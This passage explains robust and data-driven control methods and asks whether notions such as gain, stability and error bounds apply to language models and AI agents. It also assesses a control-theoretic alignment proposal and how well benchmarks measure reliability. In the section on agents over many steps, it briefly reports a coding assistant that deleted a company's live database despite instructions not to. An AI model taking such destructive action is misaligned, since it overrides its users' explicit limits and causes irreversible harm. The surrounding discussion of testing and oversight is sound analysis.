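The theorem does not depend on the distribution, so the engineer needs samples from the distribution but no knowledge of it, as *Scen-Opt* (2026), a paper on software for such problems, explains. The theorem requires the problem to be convex. Roughly, if two designs meet the requirement in some scenario, every mixture of the two must also meet it. Newer results replace the number of variables with the complexity of the solution, which the engineer observes after solving the problem. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), this complexity is the size of the smallest group of samples that determines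 the solution, and a higher complexity gives a weaker guarantee. In the example with one variable, the copy with the largest a determines k by itself, so the complexity is 1.

Campi and colleagues apply the method to a plant whose four parameters depend on two unknown numbers. They design a compensator with two adjustable coefficients to keep the variance of the output low. With 5,206 samples, the scenario design guarantees a variance of at most 1.16 for all but 1% of the uncertainty set, and the probability that this guarantee fails is at most one in ten billion. On the nominal plant, the scenario design gives a variance of about 0.12. A compensator designed for the nominal plant achieves zero there, but its variance exceeds 1.16 on some other plants in the set.

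Campi and colleagues drew the two unknown numbers in this example uniformly from a square, so the guarantee covers 99% of the square's area. The other 1% is not a failure rate, because real plants might cluster there. The researchers note that the probability may describe how often situations occur or only how much importance the designer gives them. Only in the first case does the result measure how often real machines will violate the requirement.

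The samples can also be records of real conditions. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, suggest that stability margins may be enough when an engineer knows how a linear plant varies, and that observed cases can replace a model when she does not. One of their examples is a heating controller that must handle changes in the weather, the number of people in a building and the windows they leave open. Recorded days could serve as scenarios, but successive days are not independent, so a winter of 120 days counts as fewer than 120 samples.

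Scenarios can also represent other kinds of uncertainty. In *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024) tune controllers at NASA for a collection of plants and operating conditions. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes how a scenario can be a whole sequence of disturbances in model predictive control, where the controller plans several steps ahead and then revises the plan.

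Robotics researchers often train policies on simulated plants with random parameters, a method called domain randomisation. Venkataraman and Seiler did this with random gains. The method resembles the scenario approach, except that training usually minimises an average over the plants. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the choice of distribution for the random plants is poorly understood.

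### A learned model and the worst plant near it

The scenario approach needs samples of many plants. If there is only one plant and nobody knows its equations, an engineer can use data to build the uncertainty set itself. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call their version Coarse-ID control. It has three steps:

1. Run experiments with random inputs and fit a linear model by least squares.
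2. Calculate a limit on the model's error that holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. Design a controller for the worst plant within that limit.

Their example has three state variables, each with its own cooling input. Matni's *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?* presents the variables as temperature deviations in a server farm. Without cooling, each deviation grows by 1% per step and gains 1% of each neighbour's deviation, so the deviations can grow by 2.4% per step.

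The objective weights a squared input 1,000 times as heavily as a squared deviation, so the optimal controller cools very gently. Under this controller, the slowest-decaying deviation is multiplied by about 0.97 at each step, so an error of 0.03 in the model can be enough to make the loop unstable. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the typical error in one entry of the fitted matrix is about 0.02. When Dean and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times, a controller that treated the model fitted from 60 experiments as exact stabilised the real plant in only about 80 cases.

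When the ordinary controller failed to stabilise the plant, nothing in the calculation warned the user. The robust design method stops and reports that it has no solution if the uncertainty is too large. But when the ordinary controller stabilised the plant, it often had a lower control cost than the robust one, which gives some support to the criticism that robust design is too conservative.

Part of the conservatism comes from the statistics. For this example, after a million experiments, the proven formula allows an error of 0.12 in the effect of the inputs, which is dozens of times the typical error. The formula uses only the last step of each experiment, and its constants are large. Dean and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap to estimate the error in their simulations. They simulated the fitted model 2,000 times with fresh noise, fitted a new model each time, and took the 95th percentile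 of the differences from the original fit. The resulting limits were about twice the true errors, but the bootstrap's 95% is approximate, so an engineer who uses it loses part of the proven guarantee.

The design step adds more conservatism because its proof allows the model error to be nonlinear and to change at every step, although the real error is a fixed matrix. Dean and colleagues expect that using the fact that the error is a fixed matrix would give considerably less conservative controllers. They also tried a version that minimises the cost on the fitted model and only requires the controller to stabilise every plant within the limits. It performed nearly ten times better than the version that minimises a bound on the worst-case cost. It keeps the stability guarantee, but they could not prove how much its cost exceeds the optimum.

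The combined claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the experiments produce a set that contains the real plant, and that if it does, the controller is certain to stabilise the plant. The probability applies only to the experiments. Once they are over, the real plant is either in the set or not, and running the loop for longer does not change that. The claim also depends on the assumptions of both parts. The plant must be linear and unchanging, the controller must measure the whole state, and the noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step.

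The robust step matters most when experiments are scarce, as they were in the server example. Recht, who worked on that project, later wrote that with enough data, the best approach to this problem is to treat the estimated model as true.

### Conformal bounds on model error

In *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) train path-tracking policies on an approximate model and give conditions under which the policies tolerate the model's errors. To use such a condition, an engineer needs to know how large the errors are on the real machine. A neural network model has no simple formula for its error, but an engineer can get a figure from data with conformal prediction, a general method that ranks the model's past errors.

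Suppose the engineer has 99 recorded runs of a machine. For each run, she notes the largest gap between the model's prediction of the next state and the actual next state. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 gaps she noted. This holds for any model and any distribution of runs.

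She can then use the figure as the size of a disturbance. If it is 0.3 and the model predicts the loop x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t), which has a gain of 10, the state stays within 3 of zero in at least 95% of new runs that start at zero. This differs from a worst-case guarantee only in the source of the 0.3.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings. With 99 runs, the true coverage for a particular set has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an engineer with an unlucky set may have 91% coverage without knowing it. An engineer who needs a guarantee for her own set can use more recordings or choose a larger gap from the ranking.

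A more serious difficulty is that the next run has to come from the same source as the 99 runs, and a new controller usually changes which states the machine visits. If the controller stays the same, the engineer doesn't need the model's error. She could rank the 99 runs by the largest state each one reached, which would usually give a tighter limit than multiplying an error bound by a gain. Bounding the error is useful mainly when she wants to change the controller and has reason to think the error will not change with it, for example because it comes from gusts of wind. If the error comes from friction that the model leaves out, a controller that moves the machine faster could make the old error bound invalid.

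### What the probability refers to

All three methods combine a worst-case requirement with a statistical statement, but "95%" or "99%" means something different in each. The table is for a hypothetical company that uses one controller on 1,000 machines, which are identical except in the scenario row.

| Method | What may go wrong by chance | What the company should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach, 1% violation | A new machine may violate the requirement | About 10 machines at most violate it, unless the sample was very unlucky |
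| Learned model with δ = 5% | The experiments may give a set without the real plant | A 95% chance that all the loops are stable, and up to a 5% chance that none has a guarantee |
| Conformal bound at 95% | A new run may exceed the limit | On average, at most 50 runs in 1,000 exceed it |

The company could replace 10 faulty machines, but in the second row an unlucky experiment affects every machine at once. If the company instead tests each machine separately and designs a controller for each, it should expect up to 50 machines without a valid guarantee, and it is very unlikely that every machine would lack one.

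## Whether control definitions carry over to language models

Control engineers defined gain and stability margin for numerical signals, but a language model receives a text, called the prompt, and returns another text. To calculate gain or stability margin for a language model, one needs a distance between prompts, a distance between outputs, an uncertainty set, a reference to track and a model of the loop. All five exist for some narrow tasks, but most are missing for open-ended conversation or programming.

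### Distances between texts

The simplest distance between two prompts is the number of words that must be changed to turn one into the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which differ in two words and ask for the same thing. But changing two words in "Delete the old files and keep the new ones" can also reverse the request. Even a perfect assistant must therefore react strongly to some tiny changes, so, as with classifier labels, a large incremental gain would not distinguish a bad assistant from a good one.

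Researchers can measure the distance between two prompts by using a second network to turn each one into a list of numbers. The distance then depends on the second network, which may place two prompts close together even though they need different answers. Soatto and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, group sentences with the same meaning and ask whether a user can steer a model to a chosen meaning with probability close to 1. This grouping treats paraphrases as equivalent, but it does not measure how far apart two different meanings are.

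Distances between outputs are easier to define when only one property matters. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate network scored each story. If the score missed the target, the next message gave both numbers and asked the model to try again. The requested and measured formality are both numbers, so ordinary distances apply.

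Their method estimates which scores a user can reach. If the scale is divided into ten ranges, one may want to find every range that at least 1% of dialogues reach. As in the factory's test with no failures, the probability that m independent dialogues all miss such a range is at most 0.99^m. To keep the chance of missing any of these ranges at or below 5%, it is enough that 10 × 0.99^m is at most 0.05, which takes 528 dialogues. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, but the result holds only for the chosen messages, starting prompts and scoring network, and it doesn't measure the quality of the stories.

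Feedback did not reliably bring the score to its target. With five examples in the first message, two models of about 4 billion parameters could reach scores across the whole scale within five turns, but they often overshot, even though each message included their distance from the target. A third model could not reach the whole scale. Larger models did better in a separate comparison, so these results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

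### Uncertainty sets and references

An uncertainty set for prompts might contain every rewording that keeps a request's meaning. Nobody can list such a set, so Rabanser and colleagues sample it. They test agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, on five paraphrases of each task. An agent's prompt robustness is

accuracy on the paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording,

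with a maximum of 1. They use the same ratio for tool failures, which they inject with a probability of 20%, and for changes such as renamed data fields. Most of the 15 models they tested coped well with failures and renamed fields, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely.

Robustness defined as a ratio of average success rates can hide failures caused by rewording. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in each wording, but only 65 tasks in both, its robustness is 1 even though the rewording made it fail 15 tasks it had solved. A stability margin would instead be the size of the smallest change that causes a failure, which again requires a distance between prompts.

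The reference is often missing too. *You Play to Win the Game* (2026), another of Recht's lecture posts, lists holding a system at a fixed point and rejecting disturbances among the classical uses of feedback. A request to plan a holiday has no fixed point. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute in which an agent's run is stable if its expected distance from the states that satisfy the goal never increases. The paper leaves the distance measure to be chosen for each task.

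For a programming task, one could count the tests that the program still fails. But an agent that does nothing keeps this number constant and so counts as stable, like the loop with a factor of exactly 1 that never settles. A good programmer may break forty tests while reorganising the code and then fix them all, but her run would count as unstable under the definition.

### Where the model sits in the loop

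In the formality experiment, the language model is the plant and the user is the controller. Zhang and colleagues instead call the harness the controller, meaning the software that assembles an agent's prompts, runs its tools and determines when to stop. A margin against plant error would mean something different in each case, so one has to specify the plant and the controller before calculating it.

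In most control models the state has a fixed size, but *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model's state as the whole text so far, which grows with every token. An agent may also change the rules of its own control loop while the loop is running. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists switching policies, calling outside tools and revising the objective.

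Switching between rules can destroy stability even when each rule is stable on its own, so checking each rule separately can miss the problem. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers. Rule A replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Rule B replaces the second with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Either rule, used twice in a row, brings any state to zero. But if an agent alternates between them, starting with A, the pair (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps growing without limit.

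The control definitions carry over best when the language model only advises an ordinary controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model occasionally sets targets or limits while a fast conventional loop keeps the machine stable. Du and Chan treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message and a wrong answer as a disturbance. If the inner loop is input-to-state stable, and the probability that the model's error exceeds any given size is known, the whole system should have a similar bound. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

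If a language model chooses the setpoint for the heated room and returns 35 degrees by mistake, a controller with integral action brings the room to exactly 35. The loop is stable, but the room is far too hot. A 1% chance of such a mistake per call gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 independent calls. A filter that rejects setpoints outside 15 to 25 degrees limits the damage whatever the model returns, and an engineer can prove this without knowing anything about language.

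### Perrier's model of training

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He objects that much alignment research consists of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and that nobody has a clear account of how different safeguards interact. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to society. Each layer would provide the next with a guarantee, such as a bound on its gain. Suitable control methods already exist for the lowest layers, which include cooling and the scheduling of computing jobs.

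His mathematical example joins the training layer to the behaviour layer. Write θ for the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), u for the update that the training program applies and y for a score of the model's behaviour, such as toxicity. Then

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − u(t) + training noise

y(t) = c·θ(t) + measurement noise,

where c·θ multiplies each weight by a known sensitivity and adds up the results. Both equations are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, so Perrier can apply LQG, with a Kalman filter that estimates the weights from the score. He concludes that the combination has "provable minimal expected cost".

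That guarantee concerns an average on an exact model, and Doyle's example showed that it implies no stability margin. With a single weight, however, Perrier's loop happens to be robust. Let k be the controller's gain and l the filter's, which both lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the score responds m times as strongly to the weight as the designer assumed. The loop is stable if

0 < m < 1/k + 1/l,

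so it always tolerates a doubling. But if m is negative, meaning that the update moves the score the wrong way, the loop is unstable for every k and l.

Perrier's filter receives a single score, while language models have billions of weights. With more than one weight, the steady filter in his solution generally does not exist. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. The score then carries no information about their difference. If the training noise adds an independent error of variance 1 to each weight, the uncertainty about the difference grows by 2 at every step. A filter with changing gains still minimises the cost over a fixed number of steps, but if the cost depends on the difference, that minimum rises with the length of training.

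Developers do not need this filter, because they can read a model's weights exactly from a file. But they do not know c, the effect of the weights on behaviour, and c changes as the weights change. The example therefore assumes that c is known, when c is what developers most need to find out. One modest conclusion does carry over to language models, which is that feedback can hold a score near a target if the developer knows which way an update moves that score. But a low average toxicity score does not limit how toxic the worst answer to any prompt can be.

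Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for control methods. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate models can give safety bounds. In the methods described earlier, though, an approximate model gives a bound only if there is a stated limit on its error, and his example doesn't include one.

### Two ways of working

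Recht is more doubtful about building on optimal control. In *At least it's an ethos?*, he calls AI and control theory "temperamentally different". He says AI researchers build something, test it on benchmarks, patch the faults and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Control theorists want to work out the mathematics first, because an aeroplane must not fail while its designers are still learning.

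Recht finds neither approach satisfactory. Solving optimal control problems exactly is infeasible with more than a few steps, and uncertain measurements make the problems even harder, so a system that supposedly optimises its decisions is really doing something else. In an earlier lecture post, he notes that PID controllers work for rather underspecified systems, while optimal control needs "very specified systems". In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

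This weakens Perrier's LQG example more than it weakens the general case for feedback. Integral action needs a stable loop but not an accurate model of the system being controlled. For a language model, however, even the claim that the loop is stable usually rests on tests.

### What current measures cover

A benchmark score is an average over a list of tasks, so it corresponds to one minus a test error with zero-one loss and has the same limits. It also depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with a standard harness and 55.4% with another. That gap is larger than the 4.9 points by which six leading models differed in the standard harness. The score therefore describes the loop of model and harness, and comparing models requires holding the harness fixed or varying it systematically.

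Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. One might solve the same 60 out of 100 tasks every time, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. Across the models they tested, which were released over about two years, this and other kinds of reliability improved much less than accuracy.

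Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the test. An earlier check of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, had found mistakes or ambiguities in 24 of 50, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If all 24 rejected correct solutions, a perfect agent would score 52%. Agents were more accurate on the clean tasks. Their confidence also matched their results better, because a faulty answer key makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 also found errors in the tests. A faulty test gives wrong measurements, like a thermometer with an offset, so training towards it can lower the measured error while the true error grows.

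Testers often look for harmful behaviour by searching for a prompt that causes it. Like an attack on a classifier, such a search can miss the worst case, so it shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Bhargava and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, but only for a single attention component. In their experiments, a short prompt could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. A low rate of bad outputs on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence about the worst prompt.

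### An agent over 100 steps

An agent with tools works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it reads next. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the agent never repairs, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing 100 steps without such an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Feedback can raise this chance by letting the agent notice errors and undo them.

| Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 100 steps |
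|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Correction can also do harm. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors but turns 1% of its good steps into errors, 1.09% of steps end up wrong and it succeeds 33% of the time, less often than with no checking. Delay in noticing errors also lowers success. If the agent repairs every error that is still reversible when it notices it, but each step before then has a 20% chance of making the error permanent, it succeeds 82% of the time with a delay of one step and 51% with a delay of five.

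In the control loop, an old error shrinks by 10% per step even if nobody notices it. An agent's error may stay in its files until something removes it, and some actions can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore adds recoverability to the properties worth testing, and recommends measuring the whole task instead of only its result.

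As explained in the section on learned controllers, errors in a language model's words need not grow exponentially. Even without exponential growth, the success rate in the example is only 37%, which is too low for a long task. A 90% success rate over 1,000 steps would require an unrepaired error rate of about 0.01%.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same at every step and in every task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a constant risk, measuring a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% length) should then be about a third of its 50% length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a larger gap, with the 80% length four to six times shorter. On the original tasks of METR, the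 organisation behind these measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% length of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% length of 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure the lengths for success rates such as 95% with confidence.

Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that an agent's risk of failure per step declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this cannot be inferred from the success curves. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 3%. Average success is 48% after 100 steps and still 41% after 200. The agent seems to become more reliable only because the runs that have not yet failed are mostly on easy tasks.

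Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the risk within each task is constant, the chance that two independent runs of 100 steps both succeed equals the chance that one run of 200 steps succeeds, which is 41% in the example. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, this suggests that the risk rises during a task. Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's first data release, but in the second release it disappeared when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The inference assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which the data cannot confirm. Agents may also find long tasks harder for reasons that human working time does not capture. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to separate this effect from rising risk.
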